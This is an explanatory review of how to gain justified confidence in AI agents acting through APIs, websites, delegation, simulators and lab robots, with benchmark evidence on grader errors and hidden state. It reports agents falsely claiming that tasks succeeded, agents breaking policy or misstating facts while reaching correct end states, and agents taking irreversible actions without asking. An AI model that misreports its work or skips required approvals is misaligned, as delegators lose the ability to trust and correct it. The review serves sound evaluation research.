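# Assurance requirements for AI agents across different operating environments

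## AI agents, their operating environments and the meaning of assurance

An AI agent is an AI model placed in software that lets its outputs change something outside the conversation. For example, a chatbot that answers questions about laboratory supplies becomes an agent when it is given a purchasing account, because its outputs can then spend the laboratory's money. Assurance, a term from safety engineering, means justified confidence, based on evidence and argument, that a system will do what someone claims within stated limits. For agents, the available evidence depends heavily on the operating environment, which is the system in which their actions take effect. A supplier's database holds an exact record of every order, but there is no record of how much liquid reached the bottom of a plastic well unless somebody measures it.

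### The agent as a configured system

Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* that a model has no memory between calls and cannot act by itself. An agent wraps the model in a loop in which the model reads the current state and picks an action. The surrounding software, called the harness, carries out the action and returns the result to the model, and the loop repeats. The harness also supplies the tools, memory and permissions, and runs any checks and retries the developers have built in.

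Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a critical review of agents in digital and physical settings, write the whole arrangement as

S = (M, H, E, U)

where M is the model, H the harness, E the environment and U the delegator, the person or institution that gives the agent its task and its authority. People who merely feel the consequences, such as the next user of a shared robot, have no letter in the formula. Zhu and Cai argue that they need their own ways to receive notice, object and seek a remedy. The AI company Anthropic draws the lines a little differently: Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* lists model, harness, tools and environment, where Zhu and Cai count the tool definitions as part of the harness and add the delegator.

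The formula matters because people usually attribute test scores to M alone. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar et al., 2026) ran 19 models in five harnesses on the same 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant from conflicting records. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 65.3% of its attempts in a harness called Pi and 55.4% in Claude Code. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed 61.0% in Pi and 63.0% in Claude Code. So a buyer choosing between the two models by score would pick Astra if the tests ran in Pi and Fable if they ran in Claude Code.

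The choice of model still matters. Across the 18 models that ran in all five harnesses, the median gap between the best and worst model in one harness was 47.9 percentage points, while the median gap between the best and worst harness for one model was 8.3. The harness gap (9.6 points) exceeded the model gap (7.9) only among the five top-scoring models, and selecting models for their high scores almost necessarily narrows the gap between them. The size of the harness effect also depends on the task. On *InfoOrgBench* (2026), where agents sort scattered information into hierarchies, average harness effects ranged from −0.7 to +0.6 points, while the model averages spanned 27.2.

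An agent's test results can also depend on its computing resources, the user it interacts with and its harness. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, had to calibrate each task's time, processor and memory limits to avoid distorting the results. In *UserProxyBench* (2026), the same GPT-5.5 agent's mean task reward ranged from 0.644 to 0.796 when only the simulated user changed. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) reports that safety results also vary with the harness.

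Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, observe that readers interpret the same benchmark score as a fact about the model, a sign of progress on the benchmark, or a fact about the agent somebody might deploy. They argue that only the last interpretation is well defined. On that interpretation, if a laboratory updates the model or adds a tool, its earlier scores describe a different system.

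### One task in five environments

Suppose a laboratory wants a bottle of harmless buffer, a solution that keeps acidity steady, and wants 100 microlitres of it dispensed into each well of a standard 96-well plate, a plastic tray of small wells. This uses 9.6 millilitres in total. An agent can encounter parts of this task in five different environments.

The agent can order the bottle through the supplier's application programming interface (API), which lets programs send each other structured requests. The request specifies the operation, creating an order, and its arguments, the catalogue number and a quantity of one. The service checks the caller's identity and returns an order number.

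If the supplier has no suitable API, the agent can use the ordinary website. It reads screenshots or the page's underlying structure, moves the pointer, clicks and types. This lets it use almost anything a person can reach on a screen, but a click is less predictable than an API request because its effect depends on the page layout, pop-ups and which window is in front.

The agent can also hand the purchase to another agent or to a human contractor. Agent2Agent, an open protocol that Google announced in 2025, gives agents a common format for passing tasks to one another and tracking each task's status. Zhu and Cai also describe RentAHuman, a marketplace whose interface lets an agent post a paid job for a person, accept an applicant, inspect the evidence the worker sends and release payment.

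The dispensing step can start in a simulator, a software model of the robot, the plate and the liquid. A mistake there does no harm because the operator can reset the simulation and try again, but the simulation does not fill the real wells.

The last case is the liquid-handling robot, which moves pipettes over a work surface and draws up and releases set volumes. Connecting an agent to such a machine is getting easier. In August 2026, Anthropic previewed the Model Hardware Standard, a common driver layer that lets agents discover and operate laboratory instruments, including liquid handlers. Zhu and Cai treat the standard as evidence about interfaces only. A shared driver cannot verify that someone entered the right safety limits for a particular machine, and it cannot recover spilled buffer.

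These categories overlap, and one agent may use all five in an afternoon. It might search the catalogue through the API, check out on the website because the laboratory's discount works only there, ask a technician to load the plate, rehearse the run and then start the robot. The robot takes commands through a software interface, so starting it is both an API call and a physical act. Ordering on a website is also a social act, because someone in a warehouse has to pack the order. Classifying each action is therefore safer than classifying the agent. Otherwise, a control in one environment can appear to cover another. For example, a spending limit on the API key does nothing if the agent can switch to a browser that is already logged in to the purchasing account.

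### Authority, persistence and coupling

The five environments describe where an action takes effect. Zhu and Cai use three dimensions, which they treat as independent, to describe how much the delegator has handed over.

Delegated authority is the set of changes an agent is allowed to start and the approvals it needs. A shopping agent with little authority recommends a bottle. One with more authority fills the basket and waits for a person to confirm, and one with still more makes the payment.

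Temporal persistence covers what lasts beyond a single step or task. Zhu and Cai insist on asking what exactly persists. Persistent memory, such as remembering the laboratory's preferred supplier, is mostly a convenience. Persistent authority, such as still holding the purchasing key after the order has arrived, is more serious because the budget, the policy and the people concerned may all have changed by the time the agent next uses the key.

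Environmental coupling is how directly an agent's actions affect people or the physical world. It is weakest in software that an operator can reset, stronger in live services with limited scope, and strongest in shared social and physical settings where effects are hard to undo. It does not depend on how realistic the environment looks, so a one-line API request that charges a credit card is much more strongly coupled than a photorealistic simulated laboratory.

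Zhu and Cai use the three dimensions instead of a single scale of autonomy. In the buffer task, a standing monthly order capped at one bottle has long persistence and modest authority, while a single robot run watched by a technician lasts only minutes but moves machinery. Neither is simply "more autonomous", so a single scale can't rank them. A weak model can also hold broader credentials than a strong one, which may hold none.

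However, the dimensions have no units, so two careful reviewers could place the same agent differently. Strong coupling also does not always mean a large loss. If the liquid is harmless, mistakenly ordering a thousand bottles through an API would probably cost the laboratory more than ruining a plate. The dimensions do indicate where a delegator should demand stronger evidence before delegating more.

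### What assurance means

ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), the international standard on assurance vocabulary, defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved". A claim is a true-or-false statement about a defined property, with limits on the property's value, on how long the claim holds and under what conditions. For example, "On this robot, with this model and harness, every well receives between 95 and 105 microlitres in at least 99 runs out of 100" is a claim, even if no one can yet support it. "The agent is reliable" is not, because it doesn't define the property or set these limits.

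In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) write that assurance requires a rational case that failures will stay below some bound, for instance one in a million uses. They welcome efforts to make a system more reliable but do not count them as assurance.

Microwave oven regulation shows how claims, evidence and controls fit together. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has regulated the manufacture of these ovens since 1971 and describes the scheme on its *Microwave Ovens* page. The claim is that an oven will leak no more than 5 milliwatts of microwave radiation per square centimetre, at about two inches from its surface, throughout its life. The evidence comes from tests in the FDA's own laboratory and its reviews of manufacturers' testing and quality control. Controls are measures that prevent or limit harm. In a microwave oven, two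 independent interlocks stop the microwaves the moment the door opens, and a monitor checks for interlock failure. The rule, in the online edition of US federal regulations (eCFR), requires the monitor to make a faulty oven inoperable until somebody repairs it.

Some risk remains. Bent doors and worn seals can leak radiation, and the FDA has received reports of ovens that seemed to keep running with the door open. The claim also covers only radiation. Most injuries from microwave ovens are burns from hot containers, overheated food or erupting water, and an oven that fully meets the radiation limit can still cause them.

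The oven also shows the difference between assurance and certification. Certification is a formal declaration that a product meets a standard, and every oven carries a label to that effect. Assurance comes from the tests and interlocks, which give people reason to believe the label. Those reasons can stop holding while the label stays on the door, and a model update could cause this overnight for an agent.

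Capability, by contrast, is what a system can do. Zhu and Cai separate three meanings of a "better" agent. It may choose its actions more competently, it may have access to more tools and devices, or its users may have stronger means to authorize, check, contain and reverse what it does. Only the last is an improvement in assurance, and it was the least documented in the work they reviewed. In the ShellBench results, 4,560 of the 40,871 attempts that met every criterion for correct work (11.2%) failed a safety criterion, a check that the agent had avoided some harmful or prohibited step. A buyer who looked only at whether the work was correct would have missed all of these cases. The share is approximate because another AI model did most of the grading, and when people checked a sample of 17 safety failures it had recorded, they upheld only 10. A failed criterion also means that the agent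 broke a requirement, not that it caused actual damage.

Security deals with attackers. Bloomfield and Rushby note that, strictly speaking, security is about what the environment does to the system, while dependability is about what the system does to its environment. A forged product page that diverts the laboratory's payment is a security problem, but a harness can turn 100 microlitres into 100 millilitres without any attacker. An assurance claim can cover either security or dependability, so a secure agent may still lack assurance on everything else that matters to the laboratory.

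Engineers disagree about what can justify confidence in an AI system. Classical assurance rests on a near-complete understanding of how a system works inside. Bloomfield and Rushby think this is infeasible for machine learning, where behaviour emerges from training on examples. They would place as little trust as possible in the AI component and surround it with simpler guards that engineers can fully analyse. The rival approach bases confidence on careful training, fine-tuning and testing of the model itself. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that most systems will need some of both, because a guard often needs AI to perceive what is going on.

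Guards can provide much of the assurance needed for the buffer task. A spending cap enforced by the bank, or a volume limit in the robot's own controller, holds regardless of what the model outputs. It is much harder to build a guard that checks whether the buffer was the right one for the experiment.

Four questions apply to any environment in which an agent acts: what shows that the task succeeded, which relevant facts the agent, the checker or the supervisor cannot see, what limits the harm if something goes wrong, and what remains unanswered once the evidence is in and the controls are working. These are close to the headings under which Zhu and Cai compare the five environments. For the API order, the supplier's own record shows that an order exists, but the agent may be unable to see whether the warehouse has the bottle in stock. A spending cap limits the loss. The supplier's record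 cannot show whether the laboratory needed the bottle.

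## Evidence that an agent has succeeded

When an agent tells its delegator that it has ordered one bottle of buffer for a laboratory, the laboratory can check four things besides the agent's statement. The action log is the harness's record of the operations the agent attempted. The tool's reply is what the supplier's API sent back. The final state is what the supplier's database holds afterwards. An independent observation comes from someone outside the transaction, such as the technician who opens the parcel.

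Each of these can indicate success even when the next one shows a failure. The agent may state that it ordered the bottle when the log contains no order request. The log may contain a well-formed request that the API rejected because the card had expired. The API may return "order created" although a fault kept the order out of the database. The database may hold the correct order, for one bottle at the right address, but the warehouse may pack a different buffer. The technician's check can also miss an error, because the technician reads the label and doesn't test the liquid.

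Evidence later in this list isn't always better, though. A technician who sees the right bottle on the bench can't tell that the laboratory paid for it twice, but the supplier's database can show that.

The evidence that a delegator can easily get depends on the environment. When an agent works through an API, the evidence is usually a record that a program can read after the agent has finished. On websites and desktops, checkers inspect the page, its address, the agent's answer or the files left on the machine. When the agent has passed the job to another agent or a person, the usual evidence is a status message, a photo or a receipt from that party, which is often just another claim that the job was done. A simulator can supply its complete internal state, including the exact volume of virtual liquid in every well. A real robot's controller can log that the arm made the right movements,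 but measuring the volume in the wells requires an instrument.

### Scoring the final state

A final-state check tests what changed in the environment without relying on the agent's account. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used benchmark built around this idea. The agent works in customer service for a shop or an airline, and a language model plays the customer. Each task comes with a hidden list of the database changes a correct agent would make. The customer's instructions are specific enough that only one outcome is correct under the company's policy.

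When the conversation ends, the benchmark computes

r = r_action × r_output

where both factors are 0 or 1. The first is 1 only if the final database is identical to the correct one. The second is 1 only if the agent's messages contain the required information, such as the amount of a refund. The agent can word its replies as it likes and look things up in any order. Because the whole database has to match, the test also catches side effects, which are changes the agent caused that were not part of the requested result. If the buffer order were a τ-bench task, a second bottle would fail it.

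*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telecom domain where the simulated customer can act too, for instance by switching off airplane mode on a simulated phone. Scoring in this domain differs because it uses only assertions, which test particular conditions in the final state, such as whether the phone has service. Changes that no assertion tests don't affect the score.

Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a score of 1 may be necessary but not sufficient for success. For example, an agent could issue a return without asking the customer to confirm it, which breaks the policy but leaves the database in the correct state. Both benchmarks can also check the agent's actions and messages, but *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) notes that the main score excludes these checks for most tasks.

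### False success

A false success is an agent's report that a task is complete when the environment shows it is not. For example, an airline agent might tell a customer that a $686 refund has gone through when the database has no record of one. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measured how often this happens in 9,876 runs from the public τ²-bench leaderboard. The agents came from eight model families, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro.

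The agents failed 1,730 of the runs. In 616 of those failures (36%), the agent claimed in its closing message that the work was done. In 753, it said it couldn't finish, handed the customer to a person or was still asking whether to proceed. The other 361 were ambiguous. Advani sorted the messages by matching phrases such as "successfully" and "I cannot", and the results agreed with human labels in 91.5% of a sample of 200.

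False successes made up about 6% of all runs. If every successful run also ended with a claim of success, someone who believed all such claims would have been right about 93% of the time. That is accurate enough to make people stop checking, but 616 customers would wrongly think their problem was solved. The share of failures that were false successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview. In its written reasoning, the Qwen model tended to infer that the action must have worked, without checking whether it had.

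The domain mattered even more. False successes were 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 47% in retail, but only 3% in telecom. This may be because the telecom customer can check the phone independently and object if it still has no signal, which makes the agent less likely to claim success falsely.

Advani treats this as a hypothesis, and the data can't support more. The telecom figure rests on 15 cases from the only domain where the customer has tools. Telecom also differs in its tasks, which are repairs rather than bookings, refunds and orders, and in its scoring, which uses assertions. The phrases that identify a false success may also fit refunds better than phone repairs. A better test would run the same airline tasks twice, once with a customer who can look up the booking and once with one who can't.

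Many developers use another AI model as a judge to read the transcript and decide whether the agent succeeded. Advani tested five judge models with five prompts, and gave some of them the full task specification. The judges were scored by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which here is the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect judge gets 1. The best result was 0.640, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the agent's closing message removed.

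The judges seemed to trust confident language, rating failed runs as more complete when they ended assertively than when the agent admitted failure. Simple classifiers that count words and word pairs reached about 0.83 on tasks they had not trained on. If people reviewed the most suspicious 10% of runs, they would find 72% of the false successes using one such classifier and 13% using the best judge. But half of the classifier's flags were false alarms, and performance fell to 0.70 or below when Advani moved classifiers between the airline and retail domains.

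All five judge models date from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones may do better. But a judge that reads only a transcript still has to infer the state of the database, which is unnecessary when the delegator can query it.

Advani found an even higher rate on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated personal apps. Of 1,879 failed runs where the agent recorded an explicit verdict on its own work, it recorded "success" in 1,425 (75.8%). These results come from much older models, including GPT-4o and LLaMA-3, and from two agent designs that sometimes recorded failure. Advani excluded two other designs because they recorded success whenever they finished, regardless of the outcome. The AppWorld figure is therefore weak evidence of how often current agents make false claims. It does show that false claims of success aren't confined to chatty customer-service messages, because the agents recorded these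 verdicts in a database field.

### Correct results reached by forbidden routes

Conversely, an agent can break a rule and still reach the right end state. If the laboratory requires a manager's approval for every purchase, an agent that orders the right bottle without approval leaves the same order in the supplier's database as one that waited for it.

*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) re-examined runs that τ-bench had scored as successes. The runs came from GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3, each of which attempted every task four times. A run still counted as a success only if the agent obeyed the policy, described the policy correctly, did what it claimed to have done, reported data accurately, respected the customer's wishes and answered the customer's questions. Between 27% and 78% of the original successes failed at least one of these six checks, depending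 on the model and domain.

In retail, GPT-5's success rate fell from 79% to 58%, Mistral's from 68% to 16%, and Kimi's from 61% to 27%. Mistral therefore dropped below Kimi, and a company choosing between the two by the original score would have picked Mistral, which broke the rules more often.

"Forbidden route" describes only some of these cases. In the airline domain, actions against policy made up 35% of the violations for GPT-5, 30% for Kimi and 24% for Mistral. Most of the others were misstatements, such as inventing a rule or getting a price wrong. Misstatements also matter to customers, but an approval gate in front of the purchasing tool wouldn't stop them. The checks also treat every violation as equally disqualifying, whether it is a small misstatement or an unauthorized cancellation.

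GPT-5 judged the runs, including its own. This task differs from the one in Advani's results, because a rule violation is often visible in the transcript when the judge also has the policy, whereas a missing database record may leave no trace there. Cao and colleagues reviewed all 131 airline cases by hand and upheld 94 to 95% of them. They checked only the runs the judge had flagged, so the number of violations it missed is unknown.

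A final-state check also can't reveal how the agent knew what to do. *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* (Luo and Peng, 2026) shows that agents sometimes score well because they came across the answer during the test.

### Errors in the tools and graders

So far the benchmark's result has been taken as correct, but benchmarks are software and have faults of their own. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) applied a checklist to ten benchmarks. In seven, success on the task did not properly correspond to having the ability being tested, and in seven the scoring did not reliably establish whether the task had succeeded. The paper also found that τ-bench counted empty responses as successes on tasks where the agent should refuse a request, because the correct final state for those tasks is an unchanged database, and an agent that does nothing leaves it unchanged.

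Some faults are in the simulated tools themselves. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) took 34 tools from four benchmarks, all of which were supposed to change something, and compared their descriptions with what their code did. The audit confirmed seven tool defects and one grader fault.

The clearest case of a grader relying on a tool's reply instead of the final state is MedAgentBench, where agents work with simulated patient records. When an agent sends a request to add something to a record, the software replies that the request was "accepted and executed successfully", but nothing is written to the record. This simplification was deliberate and the benchmark's paper describes it, but the agent has no way of knowing about it, and the grader uses the success message as evidence that the write took place. Published success rates for these tasks range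 from 0% to 71.33%. They measure whether the agent sent a correct request, which is a useful skill, but no record changed in any of the runs.

A telecom tool in τ²-bench has a different defect. According to its description, a phone line must be active before anyone can add data to it, but the code that should enforce this rule is disabled. Bellibatlu and colleagues modified 1,120 reference solutions to suspend the line just before the data purchase and reactivate it afterwards. The benchmark gave every run full marks, but failed them all once the researchers repaired the tool. A check of the final state can therefore reward a forbidden action, because the faulty tool helped produce that state.

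None of the unaltered reference solutions triggers this defect, and Bellibatlu and colleagues do not claim that any defect changed a particular published score. The 34 tools can't be used to estimate a general defect rate, because the researchers included some of them for faults they already knew about. They give a rate only for AgentDojo, a security benchmark, where they later checked all 25 state-changing tools and found that at least 5 did not match their descriptions.

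Graders can also mark successful runs as failures. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 150 runs that five web and desktop benchmarks had scored as failures. Two AI models judged every run from its actions and screenshots. Two groups of people then reviewed 104 of the runs, including every run on which the models disagreed. The paper concluded that 15.3% of the failure verdicts were wrong (95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%). In 10.7% of the runs, the agent had done the task and the checker rejected it. In another 4.7%, the task was broken, as when the agent had to give the battery percentage of a virtual machine that had no battery data.

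Each benchmark's errors depended on how it checked the work. WebArena, which partly relies on matching text, wrongly failed 5 of 23 runs. WorkArena checks records in a business database, and the audit found no wrong verdicts in the 24 WorkArena runs. These samples are too small to rank the benchmarks. The reviewers also disagreed fairly often. On the 104 shared runs, the share of verdicts judged wrong ranged from 7.7% to 20.2%, depending on the reviewer.

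Raising every agent's score to allow for these errors would be a mistake. Dong and colleagues looked only at recorded failures, so they can't tell how many recorded successes were wrong, and Cao and colleagues' results suggest there could be many.

Sometimes the saved records don't show whether an agent succeeded. *Can Agent Benchmarks Support Their Scores?* (Gao and Zhou, 2026) sorted runs from five benchmarks by whether the records confirmed the claimed outcome, contradicted it or left it undecided. If n₊ of N runs are confirmed successes and n? are undecided, the evidence supports a score anywhere from n₊/N to (n₊ + n?)/N. Better records would narrow this range, but unlike with a confidence interval, more runs of the same kind would not.

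| Benchmark | Tasks | Reported score | Range the records support |
|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | Phone apps | 61.0% | 15.9–65.9% |
| AgentDojo | Useful work under attack | 80.7% | 63.7–80.3% |
| tau3-retail | Shop customer service | 77.0% | 70.7–71.0% |
| AppWorld | Personal apps through APIs | 73.3% | 73.3% |
| MiniWoB | Small web tasks | 40.0% | 39.3% |

The AndroidWorld range is wide because half of its runs lacked the evidence needed to decide whether the agent had succeeded. The missing evidence was often a record of the phone's state after the run. For tau3-retail, nearly every run could be decided, but the reported score lies above the range because the records contradicted some of the verdicts. AppWorld's records supported its exact score, which shows that a benchmark can keep enough evidence to do so.

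"Undecided" is a useful verdict outside benchmarks too. For refund, permission and document tasks, *AgentEval* (Gao, 2026) compared checking only the goal with checking every obligation, such as moving the money exactly once. Over 30 complete runs, the goal-only check gave 23 passes and 7 failures, while the full check gave 23 passes, 2 violations and 5 unresolved cases. In those five cases, the test withheld a reply the agent needed from a trusted person, so counting them as failures would have penalized the agent for waiting.

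### Finishing a task and knowing that it is finished

An agent may complete a physical task correctly without knowing that it has succeeded. *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with VIGIL, a benchmark of 1,000 household tasks such as finding an object or switching on a lamp. The agent sees only what a camera at its position would show and gets no signal that an action has worked. It must end each run by reporting the state of the task, and the benchmark compares this report with the true state of the simulated house.

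VIGIL gives two scores. W is the share of runs that end with the world in the required state, and B is the share in which the agent also reports this correctly. The models Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B were almost equally good at the tasks, with W scores of 40.4% and 39.9%, but their B scores were 37.1% and 17.4%. InternVL often reached the goal but kept moving around the house until it ran out of steps.

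Other models did the opposite. Claude Sonnet 4 falsely reported success in 69.9% of its runs and GPT-5.4 in 54.0%. Across the ten models that Chen and colleagues analysed in detail, 65 to 88% of false claims of success came when the agent had made no progress towards the goal. The agents may have misjudged the scene or used the report to end the run, but the data can't distinguish these explanations.

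The difference between W and B can mislead on its own. For Claude Sonnet 4, the difference was only 4.1 points, partly because it completed so few tasks (25.2%) that it had few successes to misreport. Readers also need both scores and the rate of false reports.

Better feedback helped some models and not others. When agents learned whether an object was out of reach or their path was blocked, Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 13.9 points in W and 13.0 in B. Claude Sonnet 4 gained only 0.9 points in B. Claude's rate of false reports fell by 23 points, but the share of runs in which it ran out of steps without reporting rose by 8.5 points.

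VIGIL ran entirely in a simulator, so it doesn't show how often a real laboratory robot would misreport a plate, but the distinction between its two scores still applies to the buffer task. An agent that fills all 96 wells without realizing it has done so might fill them again. Later users of VIGIL can easily lose this distinction, though. *EmbodiExp* (2026), which uses the benchmark to test a way of reusing experience across tasks, reports W but not B.

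### Current computer-use scores

Agents that operate desktop software do much better on short tasks than on long ones. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, where a typical task takes a person about two minutes. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) introduced 108 longer tasks that take a person a median of about 1.6 hours, such as filing an expense claim from receipts, emails and bank records. The same model completed 20.6% of these in full, the best result in the paper's June 2026 tests. In August, *Qwen-CUA* (2026) reported 21.2% for its largest model. Both results predate the models released in autumn 2026, so current agents may do considerably better.

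OSWorld 2.0 also gives partial credit for checkpoints in the final state, with an average of about 27 per task. On this measure Claude Opus 4.8 scored 54.8%. Partial credit helps developers see progress, but it is poor evidence for a delegator. An order for the right buffer in the right quantity could pass most of its checkpoints and still go to the wrong address. OSWorld 2.0 found that agents usually handled individual clicks and commands well. Their failures more often came from losing track of a constraint, missing a message that arrived during the task, guessing when they should have asked the user, or skipping a final check.

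Even a full score leaves out information a delegator would need. The completion score measures the final result, while separate reports cover whether the agent acted safely on the way. The websites are copies hosted by the developers, and another AI model plays the user. This makes the tests repeatable, but the copies lack the changing layouts and anti-bot checks of live sites. AI judges also contribute 11.53% of the total score by assessing qualities such as whether an email suits its context.

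Scores reported under the same benchmark name may come from different tests. *RSIAgent* (2026) reports results on 82 of the 108 tasks, from a later release of the benchmark. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) uses all 108 but lets its agent run shell commands as well as click and type, while most of the official baselines work only through the screen. A laboratory whose purchasing agent will have only a browser should look for results from agents with the same restriction.

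## Hidden state: what agents and their checkers cannot see

Hidden state is any fact that affects the outcome but that a particular observer cannot see, though it may be obvious to someone else. Suppose a supplier starts selling a weaker buffer under the same catalogue number. A laboratory's purchasing agent cannot detect the change, and neither can a checker that compares the catalogue number in the request with the one in the supplier's database. The agent's manager reads only an order summary and misses it too. The supplier's staff know about the change, but the researcher who uses the buffer may find out only when an experiment fails.

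The remedy for hidden state depends on who is missing the information. If an agent runs a shared robot overnight and changes its settings, the harness has a record of the change, but the next user may not know about it. That user needs a notice, which a better sensor on the robot would not provide.

### Chance and unclear instructions

Hidden state is different from randomness, and repeating a test may not uncover it. If a pipette delivers 99 microlitres once and 101 the next time, repeated measurements will reveal its average, but a hidden fact can stay the same in every run. *Continual Enterprise World Model Discovery in Dynamic Systems* (2026) describes a test on ServiceNow, a platform for company records, with 25 hidden business rules. The rules are deterministic, so the same action from the same starting state always has the same result. The agent can work out a rule by changing a record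 and watching what else changes, but repeating an action that breaks the rule only repeats the failure. Similarly, a tester who places a hundred successful orders below a supplier's credit limit still doesn't know what happens above it.

Hidden state also differs from an ambiguous instruction. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents with requests such as "cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva" when two reservations fit the name. If the search tool returns only one, the other is hidden state, and a better search would reveal it. Once both are visible, the instruction is ambiguous, because no record shows which one the user meant. Zhao and colleagues conclude that an agent should look up a fact when a read-only query can settle it and otherwise ask the user.

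### Why a better judge may not help

Let s be the state of the world and O(s) everything a checker observes in that state. The checker computes its verdict from what it observes, so

V(s) = g(O(s))

for some rule g. If O(s₁) = O(s₂), then V(s₁) = V(s₂), however clever g is. If s₁ is a success and s₂ a failure, the verdict is wrong in one of them. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, proves this as a lemma in a general theory of evaluation.

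For example, a liquid-handling robot may log the same arm movements whether a tip delivered 100 microlitres to a plate or was blocked. If a checker reads only this log and follows a fixed rule, it must give the good plate and the bad one the same verdict, whether that is "pass", "fail" or "undecided". Guessing doesn't help, because the checker's two error rates always add up to 1. If it passes this log with probability q and otherwise fails it, it rejects the good plate with probability 1 − q and accepts the bad one with probability q.

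The argument still applies when the two states produce only nearly the same observations. Suppose the probability of any set of observations differs by at most ε between the two states. Zhao and colleagues prove that an agent's probability of acting before it asks a question then also differs by at most ε. By the same reasoning, a checker's two error rates must add up to at least 1 − ε, which is 95% when ε is 0.05.

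Such a checker may still be right most of the time. If one tip in a thousand is blocked, a checker that passes every log will be right 99.9% of the time, though it will miss every blocked tip. Checkers can also misjudge evidence they do have. In Advani's study of false success, AI judges took long sequences of API calls as a sign that the task was complete, whether or not any of the calls changed anything. The judges could see the calls, so a better judge could have made fewer of these errors.

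The Sophia Silva tests show both problems. The agents worked on 16 such requests, and each involved an action they could not undo. With two matching records, an agent should never have acted without asking. Zhao and colleagues changed what the search returned and counted how often agents acted anyway:

| What the search returned when two records matched | 36 earlier agents | Three newest models |
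|---|---|---|
| One record, with no sign of another | 79% | 93–100% |
| One record and a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| One record and a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Both records | 20% | 0% |

Whenever the search gave a count of two, the newest models (Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra) opened the second record and then did not act, while many earlier agents ignored the count. But when nothing pointed to a second record, the newest models acted about as often as when only one existed, so their improvement depended on having that evidence.

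A warning in the agent's instructions didn't solve the problem either. Zhao and colleagues added a line telling agents to ask if a description fitted more than one record. Most agents then acted at least 20 percentage points less often even when only one record matched. When the search returned only the first match, no agent's rate of acting differed by more than 9 points between cases with one matching record and cases with two. The line made agents more hesitant in general but didn't help them recognize the dangerous case. Zhao and colleagues prove that any added instruction, approval gate or verifier that relies on the same reads reduces action equally in two situations that look identical.

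A new source of observation can help. In τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark, one lookup tool returns the first customer with a given name and zip code. No two customers in the original tasks share both, so the benchmark could not expose this weakness. Zhao and colleagues added a customer with the same name and zip code as an existing one. When the lookup returned the wrong person, 13 earlier agents changed that person's account in about a quarter of conversations, and two of the newest models did so in about a fifth. The mistake was hidden from the agent, but the benchmark's checker could detect it because it reads the final database.

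Zhao and colleagues then changed the lookup so that it asked for a street address and returned an account only if the address matched. The extra question did not reduce task completion, which was 66.5%, compared with 66.0% when there was only one such customer. Agents made no wrong-account changes, which follows from the design as long as the customer knows the address and gives it truthfully. Showing the agent every matching account only reduced wrong changes to 4–5% of conversations, and in 30–39% the agent revealed some of the other customer's data.

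Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, tested checkers in a similar way. An agent repeatedly edited a web page to attract more sign-ups from simulated users. It claimed an improvement in all 54 rounds, but sign-ups fell or stayed the same in 56% of them. A strong AI judge read the complete files, the latest changes and its own past verdicts. Of the changes it accepted, 44% made results worse, and it rejected 38% of real improvements. The same judge accepted no false improvements on another task, where the files showed whether the agent had succeeded.

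This was a small pilot in which the simulator calculated sign-ups from features of the page, such as its length and size. The judge could see those features but didn't know the rule connecting them to users' behaviour. An evaluator with access to the sign-up count didn't need to know the rule.

Mahran also proves that adding observers helps only if one of them can distinguish states that the others cannot. For example, a technician with a balance can detect the blocked tip, which ten AI judges reading the same robot log cannot. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of evaluation methods, therefore recommends judges that collect evidence themselves by rereading files, querying databases or repeating important steps.

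### What each environment hides

When an agent works through an API, it often cannot see the service's internal rules, and the schema describing the available requests may not mention them. *World of Workflows* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in a company system where assigning someone too many pieces of equipment lowers that person's security clearance. Another rule then takes away any equipment that requires the old clearance. The agent sees only that each assignment succeeded. When agents could also see a log of all database changes, their task success rate rose by up to seven times. However, many companies restrict access to such logs, and the logs show only the rules' effects, not the rules themselves.

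On a website or desktop, an agent may not know which window will receive its typing, whether another user has just edited the same record, or whether someone has planted instructions in a page to mislead it. The checker sometimes sees even less. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that judges of phone agents reject some successful runs because nothing on the screen shows the change, as when the agent deletes an item from a database.

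An agent that delegates work cannot see how competent the contractor is. For example, a photograph of a filled plate looks the same whether the technician used a calibrated pipette or a faulty one.

A checker can read every variable in a simulator, but none of them shows how the simulation differs from the real laboratory. For example, a buffer that never foams in the simulation may foam in the laboratory.

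With a physical robot, wear and contamination may be hidden from everyone. For example, a worn seal can make a pipette deliver 92 microlitres while the controller records 100.

### The gap between looking and clicking

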